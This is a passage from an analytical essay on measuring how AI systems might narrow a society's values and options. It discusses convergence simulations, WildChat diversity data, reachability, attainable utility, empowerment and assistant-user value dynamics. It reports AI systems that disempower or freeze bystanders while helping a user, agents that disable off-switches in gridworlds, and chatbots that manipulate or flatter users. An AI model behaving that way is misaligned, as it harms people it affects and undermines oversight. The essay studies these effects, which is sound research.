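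Opinions converged on all four topics. On the Ginsburg question, the agents started in two camps with an average opinion near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Opinions on each of the other topics also converged near either 0.9 or 0.1, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The instructions probably account for some of this. Qiu and colleagues told the agents to state their updated belief in fewer than ten words, to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, all of which would push opinions away from the middle. The agents also heard from a single source and never saw new evidence, which makes convergence more likely. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can remove diversity, but not that it does so among people who have other sources of information and discuss their views with each other.

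Simulated opinions are sensitive to how they are generated. *More Is Not More* (2026) compared two ways of having language models generate opinions on the same questions. About 80% of each method's opinion clusters had no close match among the other's.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave access to ChatGPT. The data cover 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over twelve months, with a four-month gap for GPT-4, the stronger of the site's two model families. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

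They then used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and arranged these in a tree with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. Another model picked out the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

Their main index, *lineage diversity*, measures how far apart in the tree the concepts in a set of messages lie:

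D = (log|T| − log E[|T| / |T_l(u,v)|]) / log|T|

Here |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, u and v are two concepts drawn at random from the messages, and |T_l(u,v)| is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both. E is the average over all such draws. D is 1 if every pair meets only at the root, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, D would be 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair always had a thousand concepts.

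D can be rewritten as the logarithm of Leinster and Cobbold's order 2 effective number, divided by log|T| so that it runs from 0 to 1. The similarity of two concepts u and v is set to 1/|T_l(u,v)|. The logarithm makes losses look small. In a tree of 5.4 million concepts, a fall in D from 0.50 to 0.49 means the effective number has fallen by about 14%.

A more serious weakness of the index as a measure of values is that it tracks the subjects people bring up, not the positions they take. The index treats two users who ask about abortion the same even if one wants to ban it and the other wants to legalise it. If a population came to agree completely on every moral question but kept discussing all of them, the index would not change.

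#### The trend over time

Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over the year. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among users of GPT-3.5, the older and cheaper family, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups. They considered whether users were dividing their tasks between the two models, but did not think this could explain such a large difference in value-laden concepts. The overall trend is therefore about as much evidence against the hypothesis as for it.

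#### Changes when a new model version arrived

A second test, which economists call a regression kink design, used the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the newer version was trained on more recent human data, the feedback loop should tighten and the diversity trend should bend downwards on that date. Most other influences, such as users getting used to the technology, change gradually and would not produce a sudden bend.

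On the main index, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches for which there were data. Two of these results largely held on the other indices. The third, for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, was not statistically significant on most of them, and on one of them diversity tended to rise.

A bend on the right date could have causes other than the feedback loop. For example, a new version may write better code or refuse different requests, and so attract different kinds of conversation. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and describe the evidence as early-stage.

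#### The same users before and after

The last test followed the most active 1% of users individually to rule out a change in the mix of users. It measured whether a person's concepts became less diverse after each version update, controlling for the date, the user's language, conversation length and other factors.

Qiu and colleagues ran this regression with six combinations of index and data. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.030 (the p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no effect). On the main index, p was 0.07, with 181 users, and on the remaining three it was 0.35, 0.50 and 0.98. Because all six estimates come from overlapping sets of the same messages, their shared sign is much weaker evidence than six independent negative results, which chance alone would produce once in 64 tries.

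Qiu and colleagues call this moderate support. That seems generous for the per-user test alone, but the test and the bends together are a good reason to run an experiment. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users.

### Experiments on opinion in 2026

Several more recent studies of how chatbots affect opinions do not show a general convergence. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading language models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of these participants reported that the chatbot had changed their views.

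After the policy conversations with a chatbot, the standard deviation of people's answers rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. By contrast, both the spread of answers and the partisan gap had shrunk when earlier groups of citizens debated the same proposals with one another in organised meetings.

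The six models had very similar effects on opinion, but similar effects don't necessarily make people's opinions more uniform. If a chatbot moves everyone one point in the same direction, the average changes and the spread stays the same. Opinions converge only if people who start far apart move towards each other. A single conversation also can't reveal a loop that takes months to build up.

Chatbots can change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people's moral judgements more lenient or more severe, depending on the chatbot's aim. Two weeks later, the changes had, if anything, grown. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found shifts in opinion even when nobody had instructed the model to persuade. Whether such shifts reduce the diversity of values in a society depends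 on whom the chatbots talk to and in which direction they shift people's views.

Simulations of group discussion support the same conclusion. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) used language models to simulate people. A neutral assistant had little effect on groups with mixed opinions but moved like-minded groups back towards moderate views. An assistant that adapted to each user's profile had the largest effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarises two further experiments. In one, AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance. The other gave preliminary evidence that networks of people and AI systems end up less polarised.

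Lower polarisation is ambiguous. The standard deviation would fall by the same amount whether people with opposed views had come to understand each other or had dropped positions that a society will later want back.

### Diversity as an early sign

The main objection to measuring foreclosure by diversity is that diversity can fall because people freely come to agree. It can also stay high in a society that is unable to change, such as one that permanently binds children to their parents' rules.

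*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) gives a small example of both a harmless and a harmful fall in diversity. Participants tried to guess a hidden word, and the researchers measured the proportion of guesses in each game that were unique. Diversity fell from round to round in groups of people and in mixed groups, probably because the guesses were getting closer to the answer. AI-only groups had the lowest diversity, 0.37 against 0.58 for mixed groups, but their scores were consistently poor, so they seem to have been stuck. The researchers could tell these cases apart because the game had a right answer, but there is no agreed way to score values.

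The opposite failure, in which diversity hides the fact that values are changing less, could come from chatbots that flatter their users. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that such chatbots endorse people's beliefs and opinions almost 50% more often than human judges do, and warns that this can make beliefs harder to change with contrary evidence. If everyone in the four communities had such an assistant, every effective number might stay the same while fewer and fewer people could change their minds.

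Qiu and colleagues accept that a loss of diversity is a weaker condition than lock-in, but defend it as an early indicator. In their simulation, diversity was already falling well before opinions settled. But the published runs all ended in convergence, so we can't tell from them how often a fall in diversity is a false alarm. Ghafouri (2025) proposes in *The Variance Paradox* that an early fall might not last, because AI first makes ideas more uniform, and the shared forms then make it easier to combine ideas from different fields into new ones. Ghafouri expects this second stage only where people actively select and rework what AI produces, and warns that it may never come without intervention. This is a hypothesis about creative and intellectual work, without data on values.

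Whether the warning comes early enough also depends on what one wants to prevent. If the shares in the arbitration example changed at a constant rate, the order 2 effective number would be about 4% lower with the merger than without it after one year, and 15% lower after three. A regulator who saw this could investigate before most of the change forecast for ten years had happened, provided the service had not kept the number high with followers of D in name only. But the warning would come too late to save the old case files if the service overwrote them in the first week, before the effective number had moved at all.

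## Measuring which social arrangements people can still bring about

A measure of *reachability* would register the loss of the old case files at once. Reachability is how likely, or how soon, people could bring about a given state from the present one. Krakovna and colleagues define it for an agent in a gridworld as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

Here x is the present state, y is the target, and N is the number of steps from x to y. The maximum is over all the plans the agent could follow, E averages over chance events, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. A plan that never reaches y scores 0. If γ is 0.95 per year, an arrangement that people could certainly bring about in exactly ten years has a reachability of 0.60. If γ is 1, timing doesn't matter, and reachability is the chance of ever reaching y under the best plan. An assessor who finds discounting awkward can instead set a deadline and use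 the chance of reaching y within, say, 20 years.

Reachability differs from a forecast because it assumes that people try to bring the arrangement about. State courts might have a 30% chance of taking over family disputes if the communities campaigned for it, and almost none if nobody did. For the same reason, the chances of rival arrangements needn't add up to 100%.

### Six possible arrangements

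Suppose an assessor lists six social arrangements that might replace today's and estimates the chance that people could achieve each within 20 years. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Arrangement | Without the merger | With the merger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's rules for everyone | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One rulebook that all four communities negotiate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each family chooses among the four rulebooks | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
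| C and D run a joint service of their own | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| State courts take over | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D's rules for everyone | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

*Relative reachability* is the average drop in reachability over all the states on the list:

(1/n) Σ max(R(without; s) − R(with; s), 0)

Here n is the number of states, and the sum is over all states s. The losses add up to 0.9, so the average loss is 0.9/6 = 0.15.

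The formula ignores gains. The negotiated rulebook becomes slightly easier to achieve after the merger, but this doesn't offset the losses elsewhere. Subtracting one average from the other would give 0.13.

### Why a reversibility test is not enough

An older and simpler test measures only whether one can get back to the comparison state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this is the same kind of calculation with a single state on the list. The score reaches its maximum once that state can't be reached, no matter how much else has been lost, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred.

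This matters most when a task can't avoid some permanent change. In a gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues tested, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where the agent could still move it. Neither push is strictly reversible, because even after moving the box back from the right, the agent would be on the other side of it. A penalty for irreversibility therefore had no effect on the choice, and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in the corner rules out many more states.

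A regulator would face the same problem. If merging the filing deadlines permanently destroys one old calendar, the reversibility test gives that change the same score as overwriting all four rulebooks.

### From states to goals

People rarely want one exact state. A family from D may care about grandparents' rights and be content with any of several arrangements that protect them. *Attainable utility*, the measure that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, allows for this by replacing the list of states with a list of goals:

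(1/m) Σ |V_g(without) − V_g(with)|

Here m is the number of goals, and V_g is the most that someone pursuing goal g could expect to achieve. Relative reachability is the special case in which each state has its own goal, worth 1 if that state is reached and 0 otherwise, and only decreases in V_g count.

Suppose a family from D values free choice of rulebook at 0.9, the joint service at 0.8, the negotiated rulebook at 0.4 and A's rules at 0. Suppose also that people can try for only one arrangement and get nothing if they fail. Without the merger, the family's best option is to campaign for free choice, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. With the merger, its best option is the negotiated rulebook, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, a third less. If the merger had left the joint service possible, the family could have tried for that instead, with an expected value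 of 0.40. A family that only wants A's rules for everyone loses nothing in either case.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility as a penalty in five gridworlds, where the side effects to avoid were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet from reaching someone. They penalized the agent for changing its ability to pursue a set of goals, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1, and it avoided all five side effects. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, though Turner and colleagues attribute this to its comparison case and to its counting only losses.

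The most surprising result was that five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. A crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals, so almost any sample of goals will include some that it affects. This may not carry over to a society, where D's custody rule might matter only to people with goals like D's. If such goals make up 1% of the total, a random sample of five has a 95% chance of including none of them.

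A separate choice is whether to count gains. Turner and colleagues count them because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, and they want the penalty to discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising gains can also hinder desirable change. For measuring narrowing, the average should probably include only losses. The assessment should still report gains and who receives them, because one party's new power may cause another's loss.

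### Dividing the states differently

The table treats free choice of rulebook as one arrangement. Suppose the assessor instead lists ten forms of it separately, which differ in details such as whether families choose at marriage or when a dispute arises, and how often they may switch. Each form has the same chances as before, 0.6 and 0.2. The list now has 15 entries, and the losses add up to 10 × 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 4.5, so the average loss is 4.5/15 = 0.30. The measured narrowing has doubled, although the action's effects are the same.

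An operator who wanted a lower score could divide "A's rules for everyone" into ten forms instead, which gives 0.9/15 = 0.06. Adding four impossible arrangements to the original six also works, and gives 0.09. (*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) excludes this last trick from its own measure of power by requiring that an unreachable goal make no difference.)

Fine division can even make every loss disappear. *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay about Markov decision processes (the standard formal models of states, actions and chances), quotes an objection about a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller counts the blog as part of the state, no two histories lead to the same state, and every state has equally many futures. The essay disputes that such modelling choices are arbitrary. But anyone who models a society must leave out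 nearly everything, and an arbitration service actually keeps a log. A hundred yes-or-no rulings can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different logs with or without the merger, so if the log is part of the state, the merger appears to cause no loss.

One remedy is to give each broad arrangement a fixed weight and divide that weight among its variants. If free choice keeps a weight of one sixth however many forms it has, the loss stays at 0.15. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value being able to reach, and learning the weights from human feedback. Choosing the weights still takes judgement, but people can see that judgement and argue about it.

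An assessor could also weight states by demand. In their later paper, Krakovna and colleagues weight each state by the chance that somebody will ask the agent to reach it. Their experiments treated every state as equally likely to be requested, so the result still depends on how the states are divided. An assessor could instead estimate the chances from families' petitions. But petitions reflect what families want now, and one reason to keep options open is that people's wishes change.

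The assessor could also use the similarity ratings for measuring diversity, dividing each arrangement's weight by its total similarity to everything on the list, including itself. Ten variants that were 0.9 similar to one another would then count as about 1.1 arrangements, and the loss would be 0.154 instead of 0.30.

Attainable utility does not have this problem, because the family from D does equally well whether its best option appears on the list once or ten times. It does depend on how the assessor lists the goals. If A's family and D's family each supply one goal, the average loss is 0.09, but it rises to 0.16 if the assessor lists ten slight variants of D's goal.

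All of these remedies assume that somebody has decided which differences matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI system's actions very slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Turner argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) that an event has an impact on people when it changes what they can attain, and that a way of dividing up the world is good enough if it can represent what they care about. A reader objected that one would then need a detailed understanding of human values before measuring anything. Another replied that small mistakes in the goals probably do less damage in an impact measure than in an AI system's main objective.

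That reply seems right for vases. It is less reassuring for changing values, because the list then has to cover what people may come to care about, including arrangements that nobody has thought of yet. A partial safeguard is to draw up several lists before the merger and publish the result for each. A regulator who saw results ranging from 0.06 to 0.30 would know that they depend mostly on how each list divides up the possible arrangements.

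### Whose reach counts

The table doesn't specify who is trying to bring about each arrangement. Suppose the operator keeps a private backup of the old rulebooks. The operator can then introduce free choice whenever it likes, so its chance of success is 1.0, while the families, campaigning without its help, have a chance of 0.2. Someone who calculated reachability for the operator would find no loss from the merger.

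Naiff and Goel note that the original measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, both concern what the AI agent could still do. They add that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions and keep its own options open, because power gives it so many other ways to reach its goals. A measure that protects the agent's options may therefore fail to protect anyone else's.

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) shifted the measure from the agent to other people. They gave an agent extra reward according to how well others could do from the state in which it left the world, averaged over a range of people with different aims and abilities. In one example, an agent in a shared workshop takes a tool from the shed and carries it around all day after finishing with it. This keeps everyone else from working but removes none of the agent's own options. When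 the researchers varied how much weight the agent gave to others, its behaviour in gridworlds ranged from self-centred to selfless.

They also proposed versions of the reward that count only losses, or only the position of whoever is worst off. The second version makes a large difference for small groups. If the families of community D, who are 10% of the population, lose 0.30 each and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is 0.03 per person, but the worst-off group loses 0.30 per person. An assessment of narrowing should therefore give a figure for each group, as well as one for the operator.

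### Empowerment

Even a figure for each group can mislead, because a state may be within a group's reach only because somebody else is about to bring it about. *Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures what the group's own actions contribute. It is the amount of information that a person's actions carry about later states:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

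A is the person's sequence of actions and S is the later state. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about S, on average. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose actions. A person whose actions have no effect has 0 bits of empowerment, and one who can reliably steer the world into any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

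A family that can choose freely among four rulebooks therefore has 2 bits. If there are only two rulebooks and the service grants 90% of requests for either, the family has 0.53 bits. If the service ignores requests and chooses between the two by coin toss, the family has 0 bits, although each rulebook still applies half the time.

#### An experiment with bystanders

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used empowerment to study what an AI assistant does to people whom it affects but does not serve. Their version leaves out the maximum and uses the actions the bystander takes:

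E(s) = I(A₀, …, A_{H−1}; S_H | S₀ = s)

This is the information that the bystander's next H actions carry about the state H steps ahead, starting from s. They total E over an episode, with later steps discounted, and call the total J. *Disempowerment* is then the drop that the trained assistant causes:

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

The reference assistant, which supplies the comparison case, moves at random.

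The experiments used five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal square and received a new goal on arriving. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander. The team generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and counted how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

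| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates run from 27% to 96% and don't rise steadily with capability. When the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment gained the ability to move any box, its rate fell from 56% to 31%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way by accident. The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. An assistant focused on the user's goal seems to have frozen the bystander to stop it interfering. The other assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random,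 so it had less to gain from freezing it.

The assistants obstructed bystanders in different ways. One pushed boxes it couldn't pull back, then stopped on the bystander's goal square. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Something similar might happen to community D, since a service can neglect a rulebook without having the goal of abolishing it.

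Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander, this training increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

The definition counts any positive difference as disempowerment. If the reported percentages follow it, an assistant whose effect on the bystander was pure noise would score around 50%. The 96% would still be striking, but 27% and 31% would mean that the bystander usually did at least as well as with a random assistant. The layouts also aren't typical, because the program that generated them started the user where boxes could trap it. The experiment shows that helping one person can disempower another and that the assistant's objective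 matters, but it can't show how often this happens outside such grids.

#### Reachable, but out of one's hands

Yang and colleagues claim that measures of reachability can miss this kind of loss entirely. A state may stay reachable because other people or outside forces bring it about, even though the bystander's own actions no longer make any difference.

Suppose the arbitration service stopped taking requests and applied the four rulebooks in rotation, one each year. D's families would still have a reachability of 1.0 for each rulebook, because each would be certain to apply at some point in the next 20 years. But their empowerment over which rulebook applied in a given year would be zero. Attainable utility can also be high when people have no influence over what happens. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes this objection to a related measure of power based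 on expected reward, which gives high scores to people who receive rewards whatever they do.

The claim is too strong where there is a single lasting outcome. If D's families could once choose between two permanent rulebooks and the service now chooses by coin toss, the reachability of each rulebook, calculated for those families, falls from 1.0 to 0.5, which reflects the loss. Yang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a diagram of states that the bystander can no longer reach through its own actions, and a reachability measure centred on the bystander would detect that loss too. Their criticism holds for measures centred on the AI agent, and for arrangements that come and go without the bystander's help.

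The experiment doesn't test the claim, partly because the estimate of empowerment is narrower than the definition. The program varies only the bystander's first move. After that the bystander moves at random, and everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random throughout. The program records the bystander's position after three steps, which measures how freely the bystander can move around the layout the assistant has created. This estimate would not detect an assistant that waited for the bystander's move and then cancelled it, and it leaves out everything the bystander might want to change apart from its own position.

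#### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment has the opposite fault to a list of valued arrangements, because it takes no account of what people want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each step. Those eight choices at each of three steps amount to 9 bits of empowerment. The other assistant lets the person achieve whichever goal they have, but yields only 3.7 bits. By the same logic, a merged service that offered families a hundred page layouts but only one custody rule would give them 6.6 bits, while a real choice among four rulebooks would give them 2.

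The measure also misses substitutions. Krakovna and colleagues observe that empowerment can stay the same if one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable in its place. If D's rulebook were replaced with a fourth one that nobody had asked for, the families' empowerment would still be 2 bits.

Turner and colleagues criticize empowerment for depending on how actions are encoded. This is a problem for versions without the maximum, such as the one in the bystander study. If a family picks at random between two forms, one for each of two rulebooks, its actions carry 1 bit. If the first rulebook instead has ten differently worded forms and the family picks at random among all eleven, the figure drops to 0.44 bits, although the family can still do the same things. With the maximum, the figure stays at 1 bit.

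The measures also disagree in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and compared empowerment with how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happened. The same state ranked best on both measures in 58% of environments. The observer's measure agreed with a third, based on how well the person could attain their goals, in 42%. These environments favoured agreement because every outcome could be someone's goal.

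*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* uses empowerment only as a sanity check, because empowerment doesn't measure what people can still attain by their own standards. It makes sense to use it the same way here and assess the merger mainly by reachability for each group. High reachability with almost no empowerment would be a warning sign that a group's options depend on somebody else's goodwill.

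### From grids to societies

A gridworld's designer specifies its states and the chances of moving between them. Even then, calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every state with every other, which means a trillion pairs for a world with a million states. Krakovna and colleagues consider the exact calculation intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld and suggest using a set of representative states. The experiments above all used grids or small random environments. For a society, the chances would have to come from experts, simulations or history.

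Asking experts is the quickest way to fill in a table like the one above. Structured expert judgement has a long record in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where analysts can give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Experts' estimates of reachability are harder to check, because they are about what would happen if people tried to bring an arrangement about, and most arrangements never get a serious attempt.

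Errors in experts' estimates also bias relative reachability upwards, because the formula counts apparent losses but ignores apparent gains. If both estimates for each arrangement have a typical error of 0.1 and the errors are independent, an action with no effect will score about 0.056 on average, more than a third of the merger's 0.15. Basing both estimates on the same assumptions reduces this bias too, because it makes their errors correlated. A correlation of 0.8 lowers the false score to about 0.025.

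Agent-based models replace the experts with a simulated population whose members each follow rules. Social scientists have used them for decades to study how beliefs spread. In Robert Axelrod's well-known 1997 model, neighbours who already shared some traits could copy more from each other, and he found that the population could settle into several distinct cultures. The chatbot simulation by Qiu and colleagues is a similar, more recent model. Both track what people believe, so to estimate reachability, a modeller would have to add rulebooks, courts and campaigns, and then let part of the population try to bring about each arrangement.

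Such a model could also estimate empowerment, by varying what D's families do and checking whether the outcome changes. Computing power is a minor obstacle, since a thousand runs per arrangement would keep the sampling error of each estimated probability below 0.02. A bigger problem is that reachability assumes the best plan, which the simulated campaigners may not find, so a low result may mean only that the modeller gave them poor strategies. Any result is also only as reliable as the model's rules for how people behave.

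Estimates based on historical frequencies don't rely on invented behaviour. Political scientists have coded countries' regimes for each year back to about 1800 and used the records to estimate how often democracies become dictatorships and dictatorships become democracies. An assessor could similarly collect cases in which communities merged their courts and count how many had separate courts again 20 years later. Over 20 years, the 0.2 for free choice in the table corresponds to a chance of about 1.1% a year, and the 0.6 to about 4.5%.

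There would be few comparable historical cases. If none of 30 merged communities had ever separated again, the true chance of separating could still be nearly 10%, so the record couldn't distinguish the 0.1 in the table's last row from the 0.0. The record also covers only what people did, which understates what they could have done wherever nobody wanted to go back. After earlier mergers, there were usually retired judges who remembered the old rules, but an AI service that has overwritten its files may leave nobody who remembers them.

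The service's own records could supplement these methods. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose, without applying it to a real system, a calculation that needs only two rates from a log of interactions: how often people get what they were trying to get (p), and how often they would get it by chance (q). The result is a lower bound, in bits, on how much outcomes still depend on what people want:

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

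If families ask for one of four rulebooks equally often and get the one they asked for 90% of the time, the bound is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. If their success rate falls to 40%, the bound is 0.08 bits. The success rate has to appear alongside the bound, because a service that always gave families one of the rulebooks they hadn't asked for would still score 0.42 bits. A regulator could calculate this every month at little cost, but only for requests that families can still make. Once the service removes D's rulebook from the menu, the log will contain no failed requests for it.

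## Measuring how quickly values can still change

Reachability is measured as if people were already trying to bring an arrangement about, so it leaves out how long they might take to start wanting it. Suppose the arbitration service keeps all four rulebooks and grants every request, but each family also has an AI assistant that learned the family's views years ago and keeps repeating them. Diversity stays the same and every arrangement remains reachable. If labour migration then left thousands of children with their grandparents, families in community A might take twenty years to start wanting D's custody rule, instead of the five they would have taken without the assistants.

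The families' *recovery time*, the time they take to adapt, would show the difference. The estimates so far are theoretical and come mainly from the model that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and ran with 1,000 people and their assistants.

### People, assistants and a moving target

The model gives each person three positions in a space of 60 dimensions, where each dimension stands for a value that people can hold more or less strongly. V is what the person values now, and M is the assistant's estimate of V. E, the environment, is the set of values that would serve the person best in present circumstances. It may drift a little at each step or jump. At each step, the other two positions also change:

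change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V) + a pull towards the neighbours' values + small random changes

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate, and w is the rate at which people learn from experience. α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user, although the paper calls it "alignment strength". Because M is a running average of what the user used to value, this influence pulls the user back towards those past values.

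Suppose E moves steadily in one direction by v per step. V and M end up moving at the same speed, some distance behind. The assistant trails its user by v/λ, so it pulls the user back by αv/λ at every step. Learning has to make up for that as well as for the movement of E, so the user's distance from E settles at

lag = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

The paper's defaults are v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Lag | Steps behind E |
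|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 |

The pull's effect is proportional to λ, so even a strong pull does little harm if the assistant keeps its model of the user up to date.

The effect looks large when E moves steadily in one direction. In the simulations E drifts at random, so many of its steps cancel out. The same equations give a typical distance of about 0.006 without the pull and 0.015 at a strength of 0.5, a little more than double, compared with six times as much under steady movement. The assistant may also filter what people learn about the world. If half of what people know about a steadily moving E comes through an assistant that reports M instead, the lag at a strength of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

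Users get little warning of any of this. In the model, people use the assistant less as M moves away from V, but at the default settings M stays within 0.02 of V however strong the pull is. Usage therefore stays at 99.8%, no matter how far M and V have fallen behind together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Because of it, an operator can't use customer loyalty as evidence that people's values are keeping up.

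### Recovery after a shock

To measure recovery time, Tomašev and colleagues abruptly moved the shared part of E by 0.8 in a random direction. They then counted the steps until the population's average utility, which falls with distance from E, returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the pull was stronger. It slowed most sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, which means the assistant had a strong influence and an outdated picture of its user.

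They also ran a larger shock of 1.5 at step 30 and followed two populations until step 150. The population with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from E and kept using its assistants heavily.

The equations give the speed of recovery directly. When everyone faces the same E, the pulls between neighbours cancel out in the average. The gap eventually shrinks by a fraction r per step, where r is the smaller solution of

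r² − (α + λ + w)r + λw = 0

At the default learning rates, the gap halves every 14 steps without the assistant's pull, every 32 steps at a strength of 0.1, and every 89 steps at 0.5. After the 120 steps that followed the larger shock, about 6% of the gap would remain at a strength of 0.1 and 37% at 0.5.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that every such gap eventually closes, so although they describe the second population as trapped, their model shows a delay rather than a permanent loss of the ability to change. How much the delay matters depends on the length of a step, which the paper doesn't tie to calendar time. At a strength of 0.5, halving the gap would take more than seven years if a step were a month, and three months if a step were a day.

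### When institutions follow people's values

So far E has moved independently of what people value. But courts and legislatures partly follow public opinion, so a population that adapts slowly can hold them back too. Tomašev and colleagues add a rate κ at which institutions move towards people's current values. Values and institutions then settle at a common pace:

pace = outside rate / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ))

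The outside rate is how fast E would move if institutions ignored public opinion. When κ equals w, the pace is half the outside rate if the assistant exerts no pull, a third if its pull equals its learning rate, and a seventh if its pull is five times its learning rate. The paper calls this *double stagnation*.

With κ equal to w and the other defaults unchanged, a pull of strength 0.5 raises the lag from 0.020 to 0.034 and cuts the pace by more than two thirds. An evaluator who measured only the lag would miss most of the slowdown, because people seem to be keeping up when their institutions have slowed down as well.

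The formula also implies that institutions change fastest when they ignore the public altogether. Responsive institutions reduce the rate to half the outside rate, and few people would want to remove that effect. The assistant reduces it further, to a third or a seventh of the outside rate.

### Why local values collapse

The same paper proves that distinct local values can collapse into a common average because people influence one another (Theorem 4.2). The assistant's pull towards the past plays no part in this result, because the proof holds E fixed, so the assistant catches up with its user and the pull disappears. If two groups' best values are +1 and −1, and people learn from their neighbours at the same rate as from experience, the groups settle at about +0.33 and −0.33.

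Assistants can cause a similar collapse if their developer gives them all the same values. Suppose each assistant's picture of its user also moves towards a neutral point set by the developer, at the same rate as it moves towards the user. With α at 0.1, the two groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never meet. An assistant that used the merged rulebook to explain every family dispute could have this effect on the four communities.

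### A threshold at which adaptation stops

Adaptation slows but never stops in the DeepMind model, whereas Qiu and colleagues prove that it can stop in a group that shares a chatbot.

Their theorem concerns a group of N members, one of them the chatbot, who are all estimating the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a noisy observation and hears the chatbot's estimate, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, although it includes what they themselves believed earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, and the chatbot learns from the result. Let a be the weight that the chatbot gives each person's belief, and b the weight that each person gives the chatbot's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. Beliefs settle on a wrong answer if

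(N − 1) × a × b > 1

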